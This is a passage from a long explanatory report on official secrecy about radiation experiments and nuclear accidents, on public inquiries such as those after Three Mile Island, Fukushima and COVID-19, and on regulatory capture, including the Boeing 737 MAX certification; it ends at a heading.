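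Protest alone probably did not produce the treaty. The tooth survey mattered mainly because it gave the public evidence that did not come from the AEC. Public interest faded once the visible danger receded, as the historian Paul Boyer describes in *From Activism to Apathy*. Underground tests sometimes released radioactive gas that drifted across borders, but the two superpowers mostly avoided criticising each other in public, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

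### Radiation experiments on people

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American atomic bomb programme injected 18 patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it. A medical officer had just recommended releasing a report on two of the patients when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the programme in January 1947. An AEC official warned that releasing it could bring a "devastating lawsuit", and the agency kept the report secret. Laboratory directors who supported its release saw no harm to the national interest.

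This account comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, or ACHRE, which President Clinton set up in January 1994. The committee also found that in 1947 the AEC had required researchers to obtain patients' informed consent and to have some hope that the experiment would benefit the patients. The plutonium injections met neither condition, so the AEC used the rules as a reason to keep the injections secret. It barely circulated the rules among its own researchers.

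The secret came out in stages. A fuller report on the injections remained restricted until 1971, even though plutonium safety procedures were based partly on it. In October 1986, Congressman Edward Markey released a staff report on three decades of experiments (House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, *Markey Releases Report on Three Decades of Radiation Experiments on U.S. Citizens*, 1986). The staff report attracted little attention.

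In November 1993, the *Albuquerque Tribune* published an investigation by Eileen Welsome, who had identified several patients known in the files only by code numbers. She had used documents and requests under the Freedom of Information Act, a 1966 law that gives the public a right to ask for federal records. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, was already reviewing her department's secrecy rules, and she opened its files. Markey had described many of the same experiments seven years earlier, but he didn't have the patients' names or an energy secretary willing to help.

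The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found nearly 4,000 experiments conducted between 1944 and 1974, most of them using very small doses of radioactive tracers, according to the publisher's description of *The Human Radiation Experiments* (Faden, 1996). Doctors described some of the experiments in medical journals at the time. ACHRE points out that information can be technically public but too obscure or expensive for ordinary citizens to find.

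The US government also deliberately released radiation into the environment. In 1993, Congress's auditors knew of 13 secret releases. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reports that the government did not disclose full details of 250 releases near Pueblo Indian land in New Mexico until 1994. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments was not sure that modern law would prevent a repeat of the Green Run, a 1949 release from the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State. Environmental law now requires public review of such plans, but officials can undermine the review by keeping the plan secret.

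### When is secrecy justified?

A design for a nuclear weapon or a method for making a dangerous pathogen might be useful to only a few readers, but one of them could use it to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can take the information back after publication. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information.

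Openness can therefore increase the total danger even if it makes accidents less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing the full details of a laboratory's work would reduce the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.5%, because outside experts would find mistakes. If it also raised the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1%, the combined risk would rise from about 1.1% to 1.5%. Disclosing the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods would probably have reduced the total danger, since operators badly needed to know about it and an outsider could do little with it.

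Most of the information these governments hid did not explain how to make anything dangerous. Meselson's team showed where the anthrax came from without explaining how the laboratory produced it. A government can usually reveal that an accident happened, whom it hurt and who was responsible while leaving out the dangerous details. An AI company could similarly report that a model failed a safety test without publishing the method that defeated its safeguards. Sometimes the dangerous details are harder to leave out, for instance when a report on a security failure would show attackers a weakness that nobody has fixed yet.

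Officials have also argued that an ill-informed public would overreact and turn against a necessary programme. Macmillan got the result he wanted when nuclear co-operation with the United States resumed in 1958. But fear of public overreaction can justify hiding almost any mistake. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found that American officials used this argument to hide information that had little to do with national security, while publicly claiming that security was their only reason for secrecy. The committee thought the temptation to keep secrets was strong because the benefits are immediate and the harms come later.

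The usual safeguards are to let a few independent people see the secrets and to publish them once the danger has passed. Legislators with security clearance can question officials in private, and inspectors can visit facilities without publishing what they learn. These safeguards have a mixed record. From 1946, a joint committee of Congress had a right to full information about the AEC. It held public hearings on fallout in 1957, but it was generally an ally of the agency, and the plutonium injections stayed secret. Access does little good if overseers do not want to find fault or, like the Soviet nuclear regulator, lack the power to act.

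Delayed release works only if the delay is short enough. Just before the AEC began work, a group of advisers called the Tolman Committee argued that disclosure served the nation's long-term interest, and by long-term they meant years, not decades. A rule that releases papers after 30 years helps historians, but by then many of the people responsible will have retired or died. Governments that cannot publish their secrets could still publish the rules for deciding what to keep secret, and could keep records good enough for a later investigation. ACHRE found that American agencies had often done neither.

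### Did democracy make a difference?

The dates do not show that democracies disclose their failures sooner:

| What officials hid | When they knew | When it became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections, United States | 1945–47 | Mostly 1986–95 | Congress, the press and a presidential committee |
| Evidence on the sheep deaths, United States | 1953 | 1979–80 | Congressional hearings |
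| Full Windscale report, Britain | 1957 | 1988 | 30-year rule |
| Kyshtym explosion, Soviet Union | 1957 | 1989 | Official admission |
| Cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Soviet Union | 1979 | 1992–94 | Scientists, after the state collapsed |
| Fault in the RBMK control rods, Soviet Union | 1983 | 1987 | Foreign analysts, after the accident |

The Soviet delays look shorter partly because several secrets came out together, as the regime loosened its control and then fell. If it had survived unchanged, some of them might still be secret. The American and British disclosures did not depend on a change of regime. The dates also don't show how much people knew before the official disclosures. In 1957 the British public knew about the Windscale fire and could criticise the government for it, whereas Soviet citizens had no official confirmation that anything had exploded near Kyshtym.

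Democracy also affected how much was secret to begin with. American nuclear weapons work was secret, but the civilian power industry was much more open. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, the United States made far-reaching changes to its safety procedures. The IAEA's director general wrote in the foreword to the 1992 report that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of that accident.

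Even so, officials behaved similarly in secret programmes under both kinds of government. They hid evidence to avoid blame, lawsuits or damage to national prestige, and elections did not stop them. The political system made more difference to what people outside the programmes could do. Americans could collect teeth, publish the results and lobby the Senate while the AEC was still testing bombs, but people in Sverdlovsk had no comparable way to challenge the story about the meat.

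The tooth survey is also the only one of the American and British cases in which outsiders produced their own evidence in time to influence policy. They could do so because fallout leaves a trace that anyone with the right equipment can measure. Workers at a Swedish power station likewise detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Design flaws or reckless work inside a closed laboratory may leave no such trace until something goes wrong. In those cases, a free press and independent scientists cannot raise the alarm unless someone inside tells them or an inspector has the right to look.

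These are also cases that became famous because the truth came out. Nobody can count the failures that either kind of government has kept secret.

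## Do public investigations prevent the next disaster?

When a disaster is too visible to hide, governments often order an investigation, usually with the stated aim of preventing a repeat. The investigator may be a temporary inquiry, which disbands after reporting on one disaster, or a standing board, which stays in place to investigate successive accidents in the same industry.

### Temporary inquiries and standing boards

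Britain relies heavily on temporary inquiries. A minister decides whether to hold one, chooses the chair and sets the questions. Most inquiries can compel witnesses to testify and organisations to hand over documents. They normally hold hearings in public and publish a report, but only a court can decide whether anyone is guilty or liable. Ministers can remove a chair or end an inquiry early, although no minister has done either, according to *Public inquiries*, a guide by the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

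Without the power to compel evidence, investigators may be unable to question important witnesses. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a Japanese think tank ran its own investigation without that power. The plant's owner refused to co-operate, so the investigators could not interview its executives or the manager who had fought to save the reactors.

The best-known standing board is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board can subpoena evidence. It publishes the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline, ground an aircraft or write a rule. Those powers belong to regulators such as the Federal Aviation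 Administration (FAA).

There are two reasons for this division. A mechanic who expects to lose a job or face a lawsuit has good reason to say as little as possible, so American law bars people suing for damages from using the board's reports as evidence. The regulator may also have helped cause the accident, for instance by approving a bad design, and would be investigating itself if it ran the inquiry.

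Bereaved families often want someone to answer for what happened, so an investigation that excludes blame can leave them dissatisfied. Temporary inquiries try both to satisfy the families and to find the cause. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry et al., 2025) reviews 57 studies and describes the tension between these aims. Public hearings reassure people that nobody is hiding anything, but they can also make witnesses less candid and expose whistleblowers to retaliation. One of the studies found that inquiries are good at making people explain themselves but weak at enforcing change. In Bovens's terms, they provide most of accountability but must leave the consequences to ministers, regulators and courts.

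### Three Mile Island

The Atomic Energy Commission, which had reassured Americans about fallout, had a similar conflict of interest over civilian reactors, because from 1954 the law required it both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In 1974 Congress split the agency, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to another body.

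On 28 March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a pump failure shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because their instruments were misleading, the operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. The building contained most of the radiation. One projection was that the accident would eventually cause 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the roughly 2 million people living within 50 miles.

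Two weeks later President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. Its 12 members included a state governor, a nuclear engineer, a sociologist, a union president and a woman who lived near the plant. They took more than 150 formal depositions, heard sworn testimony in public and reported within about six months.

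Other investigators had blamed the operators. The NRC's inspection office concluded that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed their procedures. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but asked why they had acted as they did. Their training had barely covered serious accidents, and the written procedures were confusing. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones.

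Witnesses repeatedly used the word "mindset" to explain how this had happened. Engineers had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe in great detail because it seemed the worst possible accident. They paid less attention to small leaks, which are more likely and leave people time to make mistakes. Because no reactor had visibly hurt a member of the public, the belief that reactors were safe enough had become a conviction.

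There had been a clear warning before Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut off the emergency cooling, though luckily the reactor was at low power. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. An NRC inspector pressed the same concern inside the agency for about five months without result, then took it to two commissioners a week before the accident.

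The Kemeny Commission doubted that splitting the Atomic Energy Commission had been enough. One serving NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". It could license a plant without solving a safety problem by calling the problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants. The relief valve was exempt from strict review because a second valve could block the leak if the relief valve stuck open, and the second valve was exempt because the relief valve was in front of it. Shortly before the accident, the NRC's main inspector for the reactor completed an inspection by reading records and talking to staff, without examining any equipment.

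### What happened to the recommendations

Ten years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989) reviewed each recommendation. Few inquiries have received such detailed official follow-up.

| Kemeny Commission's proposal | Position in 1989 |
|---|---|
| Better training for operators | Utilities had rewritten their courses, and the NRC required access to simulators |
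| Better control rooms | Utilities had reviewed and modified them |
| Better emergency plans | Utilities and local authorities held joint exercises every two years |
| One administrator in place of the NRC's five commissioners | Congress had not agreed, though a 1980 reform strengthened the chairman |
| A continuing committee to oversee the NRC and the industry | The president set one up in March 1980, but it was gone soon after its report of July 1981 |
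| More staff for the NRC's independent safety advisers | They had fewer staff than in the early 1980s |

The NRC had required utilities to make major changes, but most proposals to change or oversee the NRC itself had failed. Four of its five commissioners had opposed replacing the commission with a single administrator. That change might not have made reactors safer. In 1984, Congress asked whether an independent board should investigate nuclear accidents. The NRC commissioned a study and decided that its own investigations had no major deficiencies, but it was judging a proposal to take away part of its own job.

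The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was also assessing its own work in the ten-year review. The outside evidence is mixed. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned* (1985), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reported that utilities had completed 84% of the required tasks at the 51 plants for which the auditors had information. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of letting significant safety problems persist for nearly twenty years. Both could be right, since a plant can complete a list of tasks drawn up after one accident while other faults go unrepaired.

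The industry also created its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979. INPO's inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, examine and grade each plant, and INPO shares lessons from faults. It cannot close a plant, but a poor grade can raise a company's insurance costs and embarrasses its chief executive in front of other chief executives. Every company has a reason to care about how the worst performer runs its plants, because another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against the whole industry.

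The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its grades of plants confidential, which may encourage frankness but gives the public no way to judge the plants or INPO. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, years of private criticism from INPO achieved little. Its pressure helped force out the company's leaders only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found operators asleep on duty and closed the plant in 1987. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but so do the NRC's new rules, and utilities also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns.

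### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded the switchboards and most of the emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people had to leave their homes, and many elderly and sick people died during or after the evacuation.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, then set up an independent commission for the first time in its constitutional history. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former head of the country's science council, chaired it. The commission spent more than 900 hours on hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, and broadcast almost all its meetings. It reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made, the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO).

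The Fukushima commission described the power companies' influence over their regulator as regulatory capture. Since 2006, both TEPCO and the regulator had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but TEPCO had not protected the plant and the regulator had not made it do so. In 1993, another safety body had asked the power companies to help explain why Japan need not plan for a long blackout. The regulator depended on the companies for expertise and belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

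In the report's English edition, Kurokawa added that the disaster was "Made in Japan" and traced it to obedience, group loyalty and a reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming a culture lets individuals escape responsibility. The Onagawa plant also counts against Kurokawa's explanation. It was closer to the earthquake's epicentre but shut down safely. Another Japanese company had built it on higher ground after engineers insisted on allowing for a larger tsunami. The Kemeny Commission had found much the same complacency in Pennsylvania, where Japanese culture could not have been the cause.

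The body of the report supports the explanation that a dependent regulator accepted a powerful company's assurances, which is more useful because a government can act on it. In September 2012 Japan opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a legally independent regulator attached to the environment ministry. Its staff were not supposed to return to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which had rotated officials through the old regulator every few years.

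The think tank that had investigated without TEPCO's help revisited the accident in the Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. It found that neither the government's inquiry nor the Diet's seemed to be planning a ten-year follow-up, and regretted that the Diet had not provided for one from the start. The changes included the new regulator and a reorganised crisis office under the prime minister. Plants also had to have mobile power supplies and fire engines before they could restart. Preparations for rebuilding communities after an accident were still weak.

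In his foreword, Yoichi Funabashi, who led the think tank, was most troubled by the government's response to COVID-19. He saw the same unclear command structure, slow switch to emergency operations and poor communication with the public, although a different party was in power. Officials had learned a good deal about reactors and tsunamis but much less about managing other kinds of crisis. This gives less reason to hope that ordinary disasters will prepare governments for unprecedented ones.

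The new regulator has shown some independence. In 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because an active fault might run beneath the reactor, at Tsuruga. But in 2023 it approved changes that let old reactors run beyond 60 years, over the objection of one of its five commissioners.

### How often do governments follow the advice?

The US National Transportation Safety Board has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and says that recipients have accepted over 80% of them. A federal transport regulator has to respond to a recommendation within 90 days, and the board keeps each one open until it is satisfied or gives up. An inquiry that has disbanded cannot follow up on its recommendations in this way.

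The acceptance rate is a poor guide to how quickly anyone acts or which recommendations they refuse. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board began calling for equipment that would stop trains automatically. Congress made it compulsory on many lines in 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. By the board's count, accidents that the equipment could have prevented killed more than 300 people in the meantime.

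A permanent board can also lose its independence or its funding. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the NTSB's members, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates explosions and toxic leaks at industrial plants on a budget of about $14 million a year, has been less secure. Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed abolishing it, and Congress repeatedly funded it anyway. In 2025 his second administration proposed closing it by the end of September 2026, arguing that other agencies could do its work. Congress again funded it for the year. Those agencies regulate chemical plants and punish violations, so closing the board would have ended the separation between learning from accidents and assigning blame for them.

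Between 1990 and 2024, 54 British inquiries made 3,175 recommendations, about 59 each. The Institute for Government's 2017 study, announced in *Government must act on public inquiry recommendations*, found that parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of 68 inquiries since 1990. Its best example of follow-up was the inquiry into deaths at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire. The institute's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* describes how a committee held a dedicated investigation and the health department published a detailed plan. Departments may have acted on the other 62 reports without a committee watching, but Parliament often had no systematic way to find out.

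Governments have sometimes failed to act on recommendations that might have prevented later disasters. The UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024) reports a House of Lords committee's findings on this problem. After a fire killed six people at Lakanal House, a London tower block, in 2009, a coroner's inquest recommended changes in 2013. The committee heard that if the government had made them, the fire at Grenfell Tower, which killed 72 people in 2017, might never have happened. Witnesses also linked the failure to act on a 2001 report about deaths at a Bristol hospital to the later deaths in Mid Staffordshire.

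The Lords committee wanted a parliamentary body to track what governments do about recommendations. According to 2 Hare Court (2025), a set of barristers' chambers, the government accepted six of the committee's nine proposals. The committee could not press for the rest because it too had ceased to exist on the day it reported. The Nuffield Foundation's *Public inquiries* (2026) has since proposed a permanent Council of Inquiries that would track recommendations and report to Parliament. This would give temporary inquiries one of the main advantages of a standing board.

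### The COVID-19 inquiries

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced Britain's COVID-19 inquiry in May 2021. It has divided its work into ten subjects and publishes a report on each instead of waiting until the end. In *The UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, the Institute for Government puts the cost at £203.9 million by the end of 2025, about half of it spent on the inquiry's own lawyers, and expects the work to finish in the first half of 2027.

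The inquiry's legal powers have had mixed results. When its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, demanded unedited messages between ministers, the government challenged the demand in court and lost. Ministers and officials then turned out to have lost or deleted many of the messages.

On 19 November 2026 the inquiry released its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026). Scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but Britain could process so few tests that it stopped community testing that March. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, Hallett concluded that early efforts to contain the virus "were doomed to fail". She found Singapore, Australia and Germany better prepared than Britain.

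These findings came more than six and a half years after the decision to abandon community testing. If the chance of another pandemic is 1% a year, the chance of one arriving before the findings is about 0.5% with a six-month wait and about 6.3% (1 − 0.99^6.5) with a wait of six and a half years. Officials can act sooner on what they already know. Britain held a large pandemic exercise in late 2025, following a recommendation in the inquiry's first report. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to the government's public dashboard of its progress, and bereaved families run their own tracker.

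Other countries were quicker. Sweden's commission published its first findings in December 2020 and its last in February 2022. The Dutch Safety Board, a permanent body, finished its three-part investigation in October 2023.

Democracy makes public investigations possible, but they still depend on politicians' support. The United States never set up a national commission on Covid-19, although more than a million Americans died. In 2022 senators from both parties backed one modelled on the 9/11 Commission, but Congress left it out of the final law. Separate congressional investigations followed, and Republicans and Democrats published rival accounts when the main House inquiry ended in 2024. A private group of experts also wrote a report, but it had no legal power to obtain documents.

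### Did the investigations cause the reforms?

Reforms that follow an inquiry may be responses to the disaster rather than to the inquiry, and the dates suggest that this happens often. After Three Mile Island, American utilities decided to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the summer of 1979, months before the Kemeny Commission reported. Japan's Diet passed the law creating a new nuclear regulator in June 2012, about two weeks before its own commission on the Fukushima accident published its report, though the commission's public hearings may have influenced the law.

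Technical repairs do not always require a public inquiry. Soviet engineers planned their repairs without one after Chernobyl, and American regulators ordered new emergency equipment after Fukushima on the basis of an internal review.

An independent inquiry helps identify the right problem. If the NRC had settled for its inspectors' conclusion about Three Mile Island, the obvious remedy would have been to discipline the operators or tell them to follow their procedures, even though those procedures were misleading. Governments can also react to a shock without paying much attention to its cause. Less than four months after Fukushima, Germany's parliament voted to close all of the country's reactors, although none was exposed to the kind of tsunami that caused the accident. There may have been good reasons to close them, but none had come from the accident investigation.

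Researchers have no good estimate of how many lives inquiries save. They cannot observe what would have happened without an inquiry, and governments hold inquiries into the events that cause the most outrage, which would have produced pressure for reform anyway. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that scholars still do not properly understand how inquiries contribute to change. Some of the studies they review find that inquiries work indirectly, by changing how people see a problem, and that later governments act. Others find that by the time an inquiry reports, officials have already dealt with many of the issues or forgotten them.

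The same review suggests that state capacity matters, because recommendations tended to fail where inquiries had not considered whether local services could carry them out. Telling a health service to trace every contact of an infected person achieves little if it has no laboratories or staff to do it.

Investigators' speed matters more when a second disaster can follow quickly. The second Boeing 737 MAX crash came less than five months after the first, before investigators had published their final report on the earlier crash. No one could investigate human extinction afterward, so for the worst risks investigators would have to learn from less severe events.

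### Learning from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but not those at TWA.

The FAA responded by creating a confidential reporting system and, in 1976, handed it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which removes their names, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. The FAA usually does not penalize an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, far more evidence than crashes could provide.

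Regulators can also use near misses to estimate how dangerous a technology is. After Three Mile Island, the NRC started a programme that estimates how likely each serious fault was to lead to core damage. If a country's reactors hypothetically had 20 such faults a year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a meltdown, the expected number of meltdowns would be 20 × 1/2,000, or 0.01 a year, which is one per century. Regulators can make that estimate without waiting for a meltdown, whereas they can learn little about the yearly risk from decades without a catastrophe.

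The estimate's accuracy depends on how complete the list of ways an accident could happen is. Before 1979, companies seeking a licence had to analyse accidents that began with a single failure, but several things went wrong together at Three Mile Island that year. After decades of running reactors, engineers know most of the ways one can melt down, but they may not recognise a near miss with a new technology.

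People also have reasons not to report. The Kemeny Commission found that utilities and suppliers had a strong financial disincentive to report problems, because the NRC might respond with expensive new rules. Confidentiality is more likely to encourage a worried pilot to report than a company with a defective product. Reporting probably has to be compulsory for companies, with penalties for concealment and inspectors who can check.

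Even an excellent reporting system won't prevent accidents if nobody acts on the reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there since October 2021, 85 of them extremely close. A year after the collision, it listed the FAA's failure to review and act on such data among the causes. Officials can also fail to act on lessons from simulated disasters. In 2016 British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and drew 22 lessons from it, but by June 2020 they had completed work on eight.

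There have been near misses with nuclear weapons, which could kill hundreds of millions of people. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American missile-warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. Newspapers reported the incidents, two senators investigated and published their findings that October, and the military built a separate site for testing its software. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false. The Soviet public did not hear about it until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

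## What does a regulator need in order to control a powerful industry?

Investigators can recommend a repair, but usually only a regulator can make a company carry it out. The company may have more money than the regulator, know far more about the product and have allies in the legislature. Past failures point to six things that help a regulator stand up to such a company.

### Six requirements

A regulator needs the legal power to stop a dangerous activity, preferably before anyone is hurt. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent and killed about 100 people. No law required companies to test drugs for safety. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the label was wrong, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. The next year Congress required companies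 to show the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

Regulators also need information that the company does not control. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. American regulators began to uncover the fraud after university researchers measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

A regulator needs staff who can judge the information it receives. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear regulator relied on the power companies for expertise, so it would have struggled to notice when they were wrong. Hiring is difficult because the engineers best able to find a flaw can often earn more working for the industry.

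A regulator should have secure funding that the companies it oversees cannot take away. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from savings banks, which could switch to another regulator by changing their charters. Washington Mutual alone supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue. Examiners recorded over 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in five years, but the office took little formal action. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history.

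An agency responsible for an industry's growth has a reason to overlook the industry's faults. The US Minerals Management Service inspected offshore oil rigs and collected billions of dollars a year from drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the government split the agency, much as Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

Finally, somebody has to check the regulator, or its inspections can become a formality without anyone outside noticing. Courts and legislative committees do some of this work, as do inspectors general, who audit American agencies from inside the government. Two years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, an inspector general reported that some Minerals Management Service staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. The government broke up the agency only after the explosion.

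### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler wrote in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Companies have good reason to seek regulation because a government can pay them subsidies or keep out their competitors.

Stigler's explanation depends on how easily each side can organise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs 100 million consumers $5 each and gives five companies $100 million each. Hardly any consumer will spend a day fighting over $5, but each company can afford to lobby, pay for election campaigns and offer officials jobs when they leave the government. Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups organise better (ProMarket, 2021). His article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", according to Carrigan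 and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but it became the standard reference for the idea.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege capture far more often than they prove it. They quote an often-cited piece of evidence, an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new railway commission. The lawyer expected the commission to satisfy the public while its supervision stayed "almost entirely nominal". He was predicting capture, and his letter does not show that the commission went on to serve the railways.

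To prove capture, Carpenter and Moss want three things:

1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to show it is wrong
2. evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
3. evidence that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

Stigler thought researchers could infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss reject this because an industry can benefit from a rule it never asked for. For example, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones. Requiring that proof gives large companies an advantage even if Congress meant only to help patients.

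Capture can also be partial. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes an agency less useful but the agency still does more good than harm. For example, a safety agency that would be worth $10 billion a year to the public without that influence might be worth $4 billion with it. The sensible response is to repair the agency. Capture is strong when the agency does more harm than good, so the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. They expect weak capture to be common and strong capture to be much rarer than Stigler thought.

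### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft need a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly them. For more than 50 years, the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays and supervises them. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA initially gave Boeing's representatives 28 of 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016 they had 79 of 91.

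The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. The report cites an international review, which found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 employees for about 1,500 company representatives. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, about one for every 62 representatives, and six of those engineers were senior.

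The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on a reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. The FAA was missing important information about it:

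- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four of Boeing's representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the representatives agreed to the plan.
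- In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version. Within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control. All 189 people on board died. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March, although the FAA had always had the power to do so. In this case, foreign regulators provided the check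 that was missing in the United States.

### Was it capture?

The House committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. That conclusion is less certain under Carpenter and Moss's tests. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers can look for the public interest in the laws Congress has passed, and those laws make the FAA responsible for air safety. Policy moved towards Boeing's interests as the company took over more of the certification. FAA managers also overruled FAA engineers in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

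Boeing's part in the shift is harder to establish. A Boeing employee co-chaired a 2012 committee whose recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation, and in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they felt "undue pressure". But Congress had ordered the FAA to work with industry on its certification process, and the agency also delegated work because it was short of staff. Boeing's hiding of the simulator result was a separate problem from capture, since a company can also deceive a regulator it has not captured.

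The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the plane's automated flight control software, until after the first crash. A regulator can therefore complete every required step and still miss a danger, particularly if the rules were written for simpler machines.

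If this was capture, it was weak. American airlines had one passenger death in an accident over roughly 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018. The public was therefore plainly better off with the FAA than without it, but an agency that is good on average can still make a very bad decision.

### Reforms after the crashes

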